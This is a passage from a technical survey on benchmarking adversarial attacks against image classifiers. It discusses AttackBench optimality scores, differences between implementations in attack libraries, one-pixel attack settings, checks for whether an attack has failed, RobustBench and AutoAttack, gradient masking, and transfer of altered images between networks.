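with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ(0) × ε₀ is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, or 100 as a percentage. The overall score is the average over the five classifiers. *AttackBench* prints ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), although its text says that the term stands for clean accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a successor with several of the same authors, print ρ(0).

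There is a simpler way to calculate the score. An image that needs a change of size d counts as correct from 0 up to d, so the area under the curve is the average of d over all images, with any d above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The number of images cancels out, which leaves

optimality = Σ (ε₀ − d) / Σ (ε₀ − d*)

where d* is the frontier's value for the same image. Images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack drop out of both sums.

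Take two invented attacks, X and Y, and five images, one of them already mislabelled. The numbers are the colour values that each attack had to change:

| Image | X | Y | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already mislabelled) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 10 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Clean accuracy is 80%, so an attack that always failed would leave an area of 0.8 × 10 = 8. X scores (8 − 4.6) / (8 − 4.4) = 94.4%, and Y scores (8 − 6.4) / (8 − 4.4) = 44.4%. Both have a success rate of 100% if the limit is high enough. At a limit of five colour values, the success rate is 60% for X and 40% for Y. At a limit of ten, it is 80% for X and 100% for Y.

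Y's score does not rise for being the only attack to succeed on image 5 within ten changes. The hardest image adds ε₀ − d* = 0 to the frontier's sum, so no attack can gain from it. That image also sets the scale for all the others. If Y had needed 100 changes there and X more than 100, ε₀ would be 100, X would score 99.7% and Y 96.5%. The gap would have shrunk from 50 points to about three, even though neither attack's results on the other four images had changed.

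### Similar success rates, different attacks

*AttackBench* tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L0 limit, which counts changed colour values rather than changed pixels. The table gives the averages over the five classifiers for each attack's best implementation.

| Attack | Success rate, no limit | Optimality | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 100% | 98.4 | 1,998 |
| FMN | 98.7% | 85.3 | 2,000 |
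| VFGA | 94.4% | 80.2 | 406 |
| PGD₀ | 100% | 66.7 | 1,820 |
| PDPGD | 99.5% | 39.3 | 1,826 |

σ-zero and PDPGD are half a percentage point apart in success rate and 59 points apart in optimality. PDPGD nearly always fools the classifier in the end, but it changes far more colour values than σ-zero to do so. VFGA has the lowest success rate in the table and still ranks third, because it makes small changes where it succeeds. It also stops early and uses only about a fifth of the passes.

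Success rate and optimality can differ even more on a single classifier. Under an L-infinity limit, AdvLib's version of the FAB attack succeeded on 99.9% of the images against the classifier whose gradients are hard to use, but its optimality was 0.6. Against one of the adversarially trained classifiers, the same code had a 100% success rate and an optimality of 98.4.

### One attack in several libraries

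Implementations of the same attack can differ as much as different attacks do. In the next table, the L2 results for ART and Foolbox are averages of the scores Cinà and colleagues report for each classifier.

| Attack and limit | Implementation | Success rate, no limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1 | original code | 100% | 90.9 |
| APGD, L1 | ART | 98.8% | 25.6 |
| APGD, L2 | original code | 100% | 92.9 |
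| APGD, L2 | ART | 99.8% | 71.5 |
| APGD, L-infinity | original code | 100% | 97.5 |
| APGD, L-infinity | ART | 94.5% | 77.5 |
| FMN, L2 | AdvLib | 99.5% | 90.8 |
| FMN, L2 | Foolbox | 98.8% | 53.9 |

Cinà and colleagues inspected the code for APGD and found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. Restarts normally help an attack, but here they used up passes that the benchmark needed for testing smaller limits. If one run takes 200 passes, 2,000 passes cover ten limits with a single start but only two with five full restarts. An attack that started at an L1 limit of 10 and succeeded there could test only one more limit, 5. It would have found a working change for nearly every image but would have had no chance to find a smaller one.

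The number of restarts may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison may involve two slightly different algorithms. The results list the original code as APGD-ℓ1, a version adapted to L1 limits, and ART's simply as APGD. According to Scionis and colleagues, the L1 version differs from the ordinary one in several ways, including a different update direction and no momentum. ART's L2 results also support this explanation. On two of the five classifiers, its APGD scored within about two points of the original under L2, but under L1 it scored 12 and 42, compared with 96 and 89 for the original.

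In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues attribute the score of 90.9 to AdvLib instead of the original code. But AdvLib's APGD averages about 81 under L1 in the tables for the individual classifiers, so the 90.9 more likely came from the original code.

A fault in an attack's implementation can affect one type of limit and not another, so checking an implementation under only one type is not enough. Foolbox's FMN, for example, scores almost exactly the same as the other two FMN implementations under L1 and L-infinity on every classifier with available results. But under L2 it scores 37 points lower than AdvLib's version, and under L0 it crashes.

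The loss function also varies between libraries. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD had an optimality of 95.9 under L2 and 97 under L-infinity, while the original code had 36.2 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio, which compares the classifier's raw scores for the leading classes. They report no separate test of the loss, so it is only a plausible cause of the gap. On CIFAR-10 the two versions were much closer under L2, at 92.9 for the original and about 91 for AdvLib, so the effect of the default loss may depend on the dataset.

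Implementations can also differ in how many passes they use per step. Some versions of FAB and of CW, the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough. These versions can fit fewer steps into a fixed budget of passes. If the experimenter limits the number of steps instead, they take as many steps as the others, and the extra computation goes unnoticed.

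### Crashes and a silent failure

Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three crashes. The original code for an attack called BB crashes unless every image in the batch is mislabelled at the start. Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes if an image's label equals the number of classes. Foolbox's FMN crashes under an L0 limit because it tries to read past the end of a list. Users can see when an attack has crashed, so they won't mistake the failure for evidence that the classifier is robust.

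The failure of Torchattacks' APGD was harder to notice. Under an L2 limit, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, and its success rate on the undefended classifier was 5.2%. That classifier, the standard entry from RobustBench, has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, so it mislabels 5.2% of the images without any attack, and APGD fooled it on no others. Someone who ran only this code and calculated the success rate over all images might have concluded that an undefended network resists APGD about 95% of the time.

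In their main tests, Cinà and colleagues submitted CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128. In a separate L-infinity test with one image at a time, they group Torchattacks' APGD with the original and AdvLib versions, at 100% success and an optimality of 98.5. This suggests that the attack works and that the fault lies in how the code handles batches. Few researchers would think to report batch size as a condition of the attack, because it seems to affect only speed.

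The optimality scores do not reflect this failure. The formula should give 0 to an attack that fools the classifier on no additional images, but Torchattacks' APGD scores between 56.1 and 70.9 on the five classifiers in the L2 tables. Its average of 63 is well above 40.6, the highest score on the benchmark's list of the five worst L2 attacks. The published scores of failed attacks therefore cannot all come from the formula as printed, and readers should check the success rate and the number of passes before relying on the optimality score.

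### Limits of the ranking

An attack's optimality depends on which other attacks are in the pool. Suppose someone adds attack Z to the invented example, and Z needs 1, 2, 3 and 8 changes on images 2 to 5. The new frontier ends at 8, and X's score drops from 94.4% to 61.1% even though X still finds the same changes. *AttackBench* recalculates all scores when a new attack improves the frontier, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. σ-zero's score of 98.4 means that it came close to the best of the tested attacks, but a better attack may still exist.

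Scionis and colleagues also object that *AttackBench* scores each attack alone, although attacks that fail on different images can be more useful together than the best single attack. They further object that it gives every attack the same budget, although some stop improving after 100 or 200 passes. They instead combine attacks and add passes wherever these raise the average score most per pass. Under L0, with a total budget of 4,000 passes, σ-zero gets 3,200 including its restarts, PDPGD gets 600 and FMN gets 200.

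PDPGD's share is surprising because it came last in the earlier L0 table. With 12,000 passes, PDPGD receives 3,200 and FMN, which had been second, only 300. Scionis and colleagues ran the other attacks with default settings, but they replaced PDPGD's rule for deciding which small changes to cancel with one that leaves fewer colour values changed. PDPGD's share suggests that the default setting was responsible for some of its earlier poor result. It does not prove that the revised PDPGD is stronger than FMN on its own, since the procedure favours attacks that succeed where σ-zero does poorly, and the classifiers are mostly different. *AttackBench* measures how attacks perform when users install a library and change nothing, which is useful to know but can differ from what the algorithm can do.

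The ranking also does not cover one-pixel programs based on differential evolution, which use no gradients. Cinà and colleagues name black-box attacks as a possible extension, but in September 2025 the benchmark's website still described the same 20 attacks and 102 implementations. Zarzecki and Arabas mention a separate benchmark for black-box attacks but say that the effect of the search method in score-based attacks is under-explored.

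### Settings that change a one-pixel program

Differential evolution has fewer parts than APGD, but implementations can still differ in population size, number of generations, stopping rule and colour range. Population size and the number of generations determine the maximum number of queries per image. Su and colleagues allowed 40,400 and Pomponi and colleagues 5,100, while the defaults in Torchattacks allow about 110. All three implementations are called the one-pixel attack, although the largest query budget is about 367 times the smallest.

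Random search gives a rough idea of what this means. The earlier formula for its chance of success on one image gives these values:

| Working changes | 110 queries | 5,100 queries | 40,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.4% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 40.0% | 98.2% |

Differential evolution should do better than this because it refines its candidates, but ten generations allow little refinement. A low success rate with a library's default settings may therefore be due to a short search rather than a robust classifier.

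The population setting can be ambiguous. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, multiplies the population setting of its differential evolution routine by the number of values in each candidate. A one-pixel candidate has five values, so a setting of 400 produces 2,000 candidates and up to 202,000 queries over 100 generations, unless the attack code first divides the setting by five.

Stopping rules affect the number of queries more than the success rate, with one exception. If the program reports success only when it reaches the probability threshold for stopping, it will miss images that the classifier mislabels with less confidence. Checking the label after every generation avoids this.

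The success rate can be too high or too low if the attack and the classifier use different colour ranges. If the classifier takes values from 0 to 1 and the attack writes values from 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel has a value of 128, far brighter than white. The classifier may well mislabel the result, but no photograph could contain such a pixel, so the success rate is too high. If the attack writes values from 0 to 1 and the classifier takes 0 to 255, every pixel the attack writes is almost black, and the success rate is too low.

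An experimenter can catch many of these errors by saving each successful image as an 8-bit file, reloading it and classifying it again. The label should still be wrong, and exactly one pixel should differ from the original. This also removes successes that depend on a colour value between two of the 256 levels, because saving the file rounds the value.

### Checking whether an attack has failed

Implementation errors can undermine a whole comparison. DeepSec, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019, tested 16 attacks on 13 defended classifiers using 12 measures. According to Cinà and colleagues, it drew heavy criticism for implementation flaws, and they cite a 2019 critique by Nicholas Carlini. If a faulty attack finds too few adversarial images, every classifier it tests will look more robust than it is, however many measures are used, and the ranking may favour whichever classifier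 triggers the fault most often.

A few checks can reveal such problems even when the correct success rate is unknown. The easiest is to compare the attack's success rate with that of a program that returns every image unchanged. Torchattacks' APGD would have failed this check.

An attack with no limit on how much it may change an image should succeed on every image. It could alter all 3,072 colour values to replace a photograph of a ship with one of a cat, so a solution always exists unless the classifier gives every image the same label. Cinà and colleagues take this check from 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues on evaluating robustness. Several library versions are suspect by this standard. On the undefended classifier, Torchattacks' FAB succeeded on only 5% of the images under L1, while the original code succeeded on 94% with the same number of passes. Both apparently did the same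 amount of searching, so the difference may lie in which images the library version returns.

This check suits one-pixel programs less well. With all 1,024 pixels open to change, differential evolution would have to search over 5,120 numbers, and the size of the problem might make it fail even with correct code. A better test uses the 8,192 extreme-colour changes that CornerSearch tries. If one of these fools the classifier on an image and the one-pixel program reports a failure, the program missed a change within its limit. Occasional misses are normal for a random search, but frequent ones suggest that the search was too short or the code has a bug.

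The success rate should never fall when the perturbation limit rises, but Wang and colleagues' untargeted attack on VGG-16 succeeded less often with five background pixels than with three. An experimenter can correct such a result by counting an image as fooled at five pixels if any run with fewer pixels fooled it. The success rate also should not fall when an attack is allowed more queries. If a longer run has a lower success rate than a shorter one with the same settings and random seed, the code may be returning its last image instead of its best.

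This check requires a separate run at each limit. *AttackBench* derives its whole curve from the smallest change found for each image. A curve made this way can never rise as the limit increases, even if the attack is poor, so a smooth, steadily falling curve is not evidence that the attack works.

Finally, a guided search should beat a random one that has the same limit and number of queries. If it does not, either the guidance is useless against this classifier or the code doesn't use it. Running the attack on an undefended classifier, where the classifier's outputs usually do help, can distinguish these two cases. For one-pixel attacks, random search can be a strong baseline. When one change in 1,000 works, 5,100 random queries succeed 99.4% of the time, and no method can improve on that by much. The quality of the search therefore matters mainly on images where few changes work.

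### Proving that no successful change exists

An attack program can pass all these checks and still miss a change that fools the classifier. Proving that no such change exists requires a verifier, such as the covering method described earlier (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023). That method needs a separate proof for each set of pixels.

The number of sets grows quickly with the pixel limit. If each proof covers 50 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image needs at least this many:

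| Pixel limit | Groups to cover | Groups in a set of 50 | Fewest possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 50 | 21 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 1,225 | 428 |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 19,600 | 9,104 |
| 4 | about 45.5 billion | 230,300 | 197,764 |

For two or more pixels, the real number of proofs is higher because the sets overlap. Larger sets would reduce the number, but the verifier would then have to prove that the classifier keeps its label when an attacker recolours, say, 100 pixels at once. That claim is much stronger than the experimenter needs and is often false even when no three-pixel attack exists. When a proof fails, the verifier has to split the set into smaller ones. Covering all groups of three pixels with sets of ten would take at least 1.49 million proofs for a single image.

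Because of this cost, a verifier may leave some images undecided, but its results still narrow the possible range of the true success rate. In the earlier example, a one-pixel attack fooled the classifier on 261 of 870 correctly labelled images. If a verifier proved that no one-pixel change works on 500 of the others, 109 images would remain undecided. The true one-pixel success rate would then lie between 30.0% (261/870) and 42.5% (370/870).

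## Comparing success rates across classifiers

The same one-pixel program usually has different success rates on different classifiers. A classifier may have a lower rate because it is more robust, or because it resizes its input, reports its probabilities in a way that misleads the search, or includes a defence that obstructs the attack without removing any errors.

### Why the rate changes with the classifier

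Changing a pixel fools a classifier if it shifts the scores by more than the gap between the true class and the next-highest class. Both the shift and the gap depend on the classifier's architecture and training.

Training also affects clean accuracy, and therefore which images count toward the success rate. Bunzel compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard ones of the same or a closely related architecture. Clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average for classifiers trained against L-infinity attacks and 3.5 points lower for those trained against L2 attacks. The images that a less accurate classifier gets wrong are probably difficult ones that would have been easy to attack. Leaving them out can lower the attack success rate and make the classifier look more robust than it is. An experimenter can avoid this by attacking only images that both classifiers label correctly.

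The mix of classes in the sample also affects the success rate. *RobustBench* reports that networks trained against L-infinity attacks are unusually weak on deer, so a sample with many deer would raise the success rate against them. Networks trained against L2 attacks do not have this weakness.

A classifier's confidence can affect how well an attack works without affecting the classifier's robustness. Suppose a classifier gives an image a raw score of 9 for "ship", 6 for "truck" and much less for everything else. The probability of "ship" is about 95%. If a developer multiplies all raw scores by ten, the gap between the top two grows from 3 to 30, and the probability of "ship" differs from 100% by about one part in ten trillion. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 100%. The classifier still assigns every image the same label, so the same pixel changes still fool it. But a program like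 Su and colleagues', which searches for changes that lower the probability of the true class, gets 100% for nearly every candidate and has no way to rank them.

By contrast, *RobustBench* reports that most networks adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks are underconfident. On average, their stated probabilities differed from their actual accuracy by 21 points, compared with 4 points for a standard network. Su and colleagues' targeted search, which stops only at a probability of 50%, would waste more queries after succeeding on such a network.

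### When the classifier enlarges the image

Some networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged to seven times their width and height before these networks can classify them. Changing a pixel before the enlargement is a very different attack from changing one afterwards.

If the program enlarges an image by repeating each pixel, an attacker who recolours one pixel of the original changes a block of 49 pixels in the enlarged image. If it blends neighbouring pixels with bilinear interpolation, the change spreads over 169 pixels and fades towards the edges. An attacker who instead recolours one pixel of the enlarged image changes an area only 1/49 the size of an original pixel. The result may not correspond to any CIFAR-10 image, because enlarging a 32-by-32 picture could not produce it.

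Enlarging the image also makes the search harder. An enlarged image has 50,176 positions, so a program like CornerSearch, which tries eight extreme colours at each position, would have 401,408 candidates instead of 8,192. A budget of 10,000 queries would cover all the candidates for the original image but only 2.5% of those for the enlarged one.

When images are resized, the same pixel limit can also cover a different number of original pixels in each one. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) tested attacks on photographs of traffic signs that ranged from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, all resized to 224 by 224, and allowed 600 changed pixels. In the smallest photographs, 600 pixels of the resized image cover less area than three original pixels. Papers should therefore state the resolution at which they count pixels.

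Other processing steps raise the same issue. In 2023, Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt tested spatial smoothing as one of several defences against the one-pixel attack. A common form of smoothing replaces each colour value with the median of its neighbourhood, which would remove a single white pixel from a black hull. If an experimenter creates the attacked images without the filter and then applies it, the success rate will probably be low. An attacker who runs the search with the filter in place may still find changes that survive it, so the attack should target the whole system, including the filter.

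### One program, seven networks

*One Pixel Attack* (Hyperparticle, 2018) implements Su and colleagues' attack in Keras, a Python library for neural networks, and gives results for seven CIFAR-10 networks. Each experiment used 100 images, a population of 400 and up to 75 iterations, which allows about 30,400 queries per image. The table gives the untargeted success rates, with 95% Wilson intervals added for one and five pixels.

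| Network | Clean accuracy | One pixel | Three pixels | Five pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% (53.2–71.8%) | 92% | 93% (86.3–96.6%) |
| Pure CNN | 88.8% | 13% (7.8–21.0%) | 58% | 63% (53.2–71.8%) |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% (25.5–43.7%) | 73% | 73% (63.6–80.7%) |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% (25.5–43.7%) | 79% | 79% (70.0–85.8%) |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% (22.8–40.6%) | 71% | 69% (59.4–77.2%) |
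| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% (12.5–27.8%) | 58% | 65% (55.3–73.6%) |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 19% (12.5–27.8%) | 39% | 36% (27.3–45.8%) |

Clean accuracy predicts these rates poorly. LeNet has the lowest clean accuracy and is the easiest to fool, but CapsNet has the second lowest and is among the hardest to fool. CapsNet is a capsule network, which groups its neurons into small vectors. Hyperparticle describes it as more resilient to the attack than all the other networks, though still vulnerable.

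CapsNet was the most resistant network to three- and five-pixel attacks. With three pixels, the attack succeeded on 39% of images against CapsNet and 58% against the next most resistant networks, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.7 for independent samples). With one pixel, it succeeded on 13% of images against Pure CNN and 19% against CapsNet. This difference could easily be due to chance (z = 1.2), so the data don't show which of the two is more resistant to one-pixel attacks.

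The README does not specify whether the 100 images include ones that the network already mislabelled. If they were random test images, CapsNet would have got about 20 wrong before any attack, enough to account for all 19 of its one-pixel successes. If the network had labelled all 100 correctly, the rates are valid but don't reflect differences in accuracy before the attack. The one-pixel attack has a 19% success rate on both Wide ResNet and CapsNet, but their robust accuracies would be about 77% and 65%.

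DenseNet and CapsNet appear slightly harder to fool with five pixels than with three, but as with Wang and colleagues' attack on VGG-16, this cannot be a real effect. Chance could explain the drops of two and three points if each experiment drew new images, but the search was probably also incomplete. Averaged over the seven networks, the success rate rose from 30% with one pixel to 67% with three, then only to 68% with five. The five-pixel search had to set more values without extra queries. Zhong and Liu later reduced a standard ResNet-18 to 0.5% robust accuracy by changing at most ten pixels, which also suggests that many images that survived the five-pixel attack were not robust.

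The README's heading gives 100 samples, but the targeted rates come from a smaller sample. Every targeted rate is a multiple of 1/90 (34.4% is 31/90 and 1.11% is 1/90), which would fit ten images with nine targets each. CapsNet's one-pixel targeted rate was 0%, but zero successes on ten images would be compatible with the attacker being able to reach at least one target on up to 28% of images.

Attack success rates also vary between networks with the same architecture name. Three groups ran untargeted one-pixel attacks on a Network in Network. Su and colleagues reported 35.2%, Hyperparticle 34% and Wang and colleagues 21.0%. Wang and colleagues' interval, 17.7% to 24.8%, does not overlap Hyperparticle's. Differences in the networks' training or the search settings could explain the gap, as they could for the results on VGG-16 and AllConv.

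### Gradient masking

Some defences stop an attack from finding a classifier's errors without removing them, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a classifier rounds every colour value to 0 or 255 before using it. Almost any tiny change to a pixel then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a white-box attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. Changing the pixel from black to white may still produce a wrong label.

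Gradient masking can also arise by accident during training. Zhong and Liu trained a network against PGD₀, a white-box attack with an L0 limit. The network's robust accuracy was 56.0% against PGD₀ with 20 pixels, but only 2.9% against Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients.

One explanation for gradient masking under L0 limits is the limit itself. After each step, the attack can keep only the permitted number of changed pixels, so the actual change can differ greatly from the gradient's direction. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and use a black-box attack such as Sparse-RS, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. If it does, the experimenter should suspect gradient masking or a weak attack.

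A network can also learn to resist one weak attack but not stronger ones. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained a network against an attack that took only one gradient step. The network correctly labelled 90.4% of images after that attack, compared with 77.5% of unmodified images. Its robust accuracy against a stronger set of attacks was 0.0%, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. According to their tests, the main cause was that the one-step attack chose poor pixel positions, so the network never learned to resist attacks that chose better ones.

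One-pixel programs based on differential evolution do not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop them. But they need informative scores, which a defence can disrupt by rounding the probabilities or by adding randomness, as Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's DefEnSyn does. To support a claim of robustness, an experimenter should therefore use attacks that rely on different information, including at least one designed for the defence being tested.

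### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack combines four attacks for this reason. According to *RobustBench*, it runs them in this order:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability the classifier gives the true class
2. APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio
3. a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search

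The difference-of-logits ratio avoids the confidence problem described above. For a correctly labelled image, it is the gap between the two highest raw scores divided by the gap between the highest and the third highest. With scores of 9, 6 and 3, the ratio is (9 − 6) / (9 − 3) = 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it at 0.5, so a developer can't weaken the attack just by making the classifier more confident.

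Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to fool, so the final robust accuracy counts an image only if all four attacks fail on it. The success rates of the individual attacks are therefore not comparable. Square Attack runs last and gets only the most difficult images, so it may add few successes even if it would have done well on the full test set.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that AutoAttack is likely to test reliably. *RobustBench* lists three requirements:

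- The classifier's gradients must not generally be zero.
- It must give the same output every time it receives the same image.
- It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

DefEnSyn would fail the second requirement because it chooses a repair program at random for each input. The rules exclude such defences because no standard test of them is reliable enough, which does not mean the defences are useless. Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained model. RobustBench may list a result temporarily if the model is missing, but marks it as unverified.

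AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks finish. This rule came from a defence by Xiao and colleagues, whose paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one lowered the accuracy to 7.4%. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any other attack has achieved, if it is below AutoAttack's figure.

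AutoAttack is still in wide use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool for RobustBench. In July 2026, Bunzel reported that the newest classifier on the leaderboard dated from 2024. These were the best CIFAR-10 entries:

| Limit | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
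| L2, 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% |

The last column uses the usual conversion, which for the L2 entry gives 1 − 87.28 / 95.51 = 8.6%. The two classifiers faced different limits, and Bunzel describes the L2 limit as the weaker threat, so this figure does not show that the L2 classifier is more robust.

Sources disagree about which classifier ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson first on CIFAR-10. The leading MeanSparse entry has the same architecture, and MeanSparse modifies a network after training, so the two classifiers may be closely related.

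*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also shows why a score from AutoAttack may not match the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper runs AutoAttack without FAB on only a quarter of the test images, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Leaving out FAB may have contributed, but the choice of images could explain the whole difference. For a classifier with 70% robust accuracy, accuracy on a random quarter of the test set would typically differ from accuracy on the full set by about 0.8 points.

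*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are so strong that even simple detectors catch them almost every time, and that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The objection about detectors matters for systems that can reject suspicious images, but RobustBench's threat model has no detector, so its rates measure only how often the classifier gives a wrong label.

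The leaderboard is also of limited use for ranking attacks. On one CIFAR-10 classifier that researchers had attacked many times, *RobustBench* reported that the best attack led the second best by 0.03 percentage points and the second led the third by 0.04. These gaps are three and four images out of 10,000 test images. A new attack needs to be tested on several classifiers, because researchers can easily tune it to just one.

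RobustBench has no leaderboard for few-pixel attacks. *RobustBench* mentioned L0 limits as a possible extension, but all four leaderboards that Bunzel reviewed in 2026 use L-infinity or L2 limits. Zhong and Liu offer a substitute, Sparse-AutoAttack. It runs two versions of their white-box attack sPGD, followed by Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each.

### Does L-infinity or L2 training help against few-pixel attacks?

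Training against L-infinity or L2 attacks may not protect a network from few-pixel attacks. A one-pixel attack can change a colour value far more than L-infinity training does, and turning one black pixel white changes the image by more than three times the usual L2 limit.

Early tests found that training networks against adversarial attacks partly protected them from attacks that change few pixels. In 2019, Croce and Hein used 500 images to compare networks trained against L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the networks trained against L0 and L2 attacks were the most robust to changes in a limited number of pixels. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) tested SparseFool, a white-box attack that tries to change few pixels, on a CIFAR-10 network. L-infinity training raised the median number of changed pixels from about 13 to 25,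 but the attack took less than half as long on the trained network.

Zhong and Liu published a more complete comparison. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may recolour ten pixels. The last column gives Sparse-AutoAttack's success rate on images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, calculated from the robust accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CornerSearch | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Success rate |
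|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L-infinity (PORT) | 84.6% | 36.7% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 70.4% |
| L2 (PORT) | 89.8% | 46.8% | 37.7% | 30.6% | 65.9% |
| L1 (APGD) | 80.7% | 51.4% | 51.1% | 45.9% | 43.1% |
| L0 (PGD₀) | 85.8% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 15.1% | 82.4% |
| L0 (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 20.3% |

CornerSearch ran on 1,000 images because it is slow. The other attacks used the whole test set.

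The standard, L-infinity and L2 networks in the table are all ResNet-18s, so architecture does not explain the differences between them. Both kinds of adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rates, but the attacks still succeeded on about two thirds or more of correctly labelled images. L1 training offered more protection, possibly because L1 attacks concentrate their changes on fewer pixels.

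The protection fades quickly as the pixel limit rises. Between 10 and 20 pixels, robust accuracy fell from 25.0% to 6.7% for the L-infinity network and from 30.6% to 4.9% for the L2 network, so the L2 network was more robust at 10 pixels but less robust at 20. None of these tests used a single pixel, so they do not measure how much L-infinity or L2 training would help against a one-pixel attack.

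Training against a few-pixel attack does not help much if the attack is weak. The network trained against PGD₀ was easier to fool than the one trained against L-infinity attacks. sTRADES trains against the stronger sPGD attack, using a loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. It worked best when the training attack could change many more pixels than the test attack. When the test attack could change 20 pixels, raising the training limit from 20 to 120 pixels increased robust accuracy from 34.0% to 61.7%.

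Even that 61.7% is probably too high. Zhong and Liu also ran Sparse-AutoAttack with the changed pixels restricted to two three-by-three patches, and the robust accuracy of what appears to be the same network was then 46.7%. Two such patches contain at most 18 pixels, so every successful attack was also within the 20-pixel limit. If the network is the same, its true robust accuracy with 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, and the attack that could change any 20 pixels must have missed many changes that would have worked, even though it combined white-box and black-box searches.

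More recent work has tried to reduce the computation this training needs. sTRADES takes 20 attack steps for every update of the network. Zhong and colleagues found that cutting this to one step reduced its robust accuracy with 20 pixels from 61.7% to 31.0%. For sAT, a simpler method with the same attack, robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0%. Their method, Fast-LS-ℓ₀, also takes one step but trains with soft labels and a loss similar to that of sTRADES. They report that it prevents catastrophic overfitting and narrows the gap to 20-step training.

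### Transferring images and reusing programs

The results so far come from rerunning an attack on each classifier. An attacker can also reuse something from an attack on one classifier to attack another.

| Experiment | What the attacker reuses | Queries to the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the attack | The attack code | A full search for each image |
| Transferring an image | The finished altered image | One for each image, to check the label |
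| Reusing an OPPSLA program | The rules for ordering the candidates | A new search for each image, ideally a short one |

Transferred images usually have a lower success rate than an attack rerun on the new classifier, because the attacker chose their pixels to fool a different classifier. A low transfer rate therefore does not show that the new classifier is robust, since a new search might find a different pixel that works.

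Transfer rates also need a clear denominator. Suppose an attack on classifier A succeeds on 400 of 1,000 images, and 100 of those 400 altered images also fool classifier B. The transfer rate is 25% if the denominator is the successful images and 10% if it is all images. Both figures should exclude images that B mislabels when unaltered.

Zhong and Liu tested transfer between two standard CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, with a limit of 20 pixels:

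| Attack | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to VGG11 | ResNet-18 to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 28.4% | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| sPGD, sparse gradient | 43.9% | 48.0% | 50.8% |
| sPGD, full gradient | 40.0% | 56.7% | 52.7% |

The sPGD images transferred better than the Sparse-RS images in both directions. But in the last column, Sparse-RS succeeded on only 33.0% of images, even on the network it had made them for, whereas in the paper's main results it fooled a standard ResNet-18 on every image at the same pixel limit. The conditions must have differed, so these rates are better for comparing the attacks with each other than for estimating how often a 20-pixel image transfers.

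The direction of transfer can also matter. *RobustBench* reports that, for the networks in its collection, altered images transferred well between standard networks, between adversarially trained ones, and from standard to adversarially trained ones, but poorly from adversarially trained to standard ones. An average over many pairs of classifiers would hide this difference.

An OPPSLA program reused on a new classifier can find a different pixel for the same image, because it tests candidates on that classifier and uses the outputs to decide what to try next. AutoDA, which Fu and colleagues also developed on a different classifier from the ones they attacked, uses the attacked classifier's outputs in the same way.

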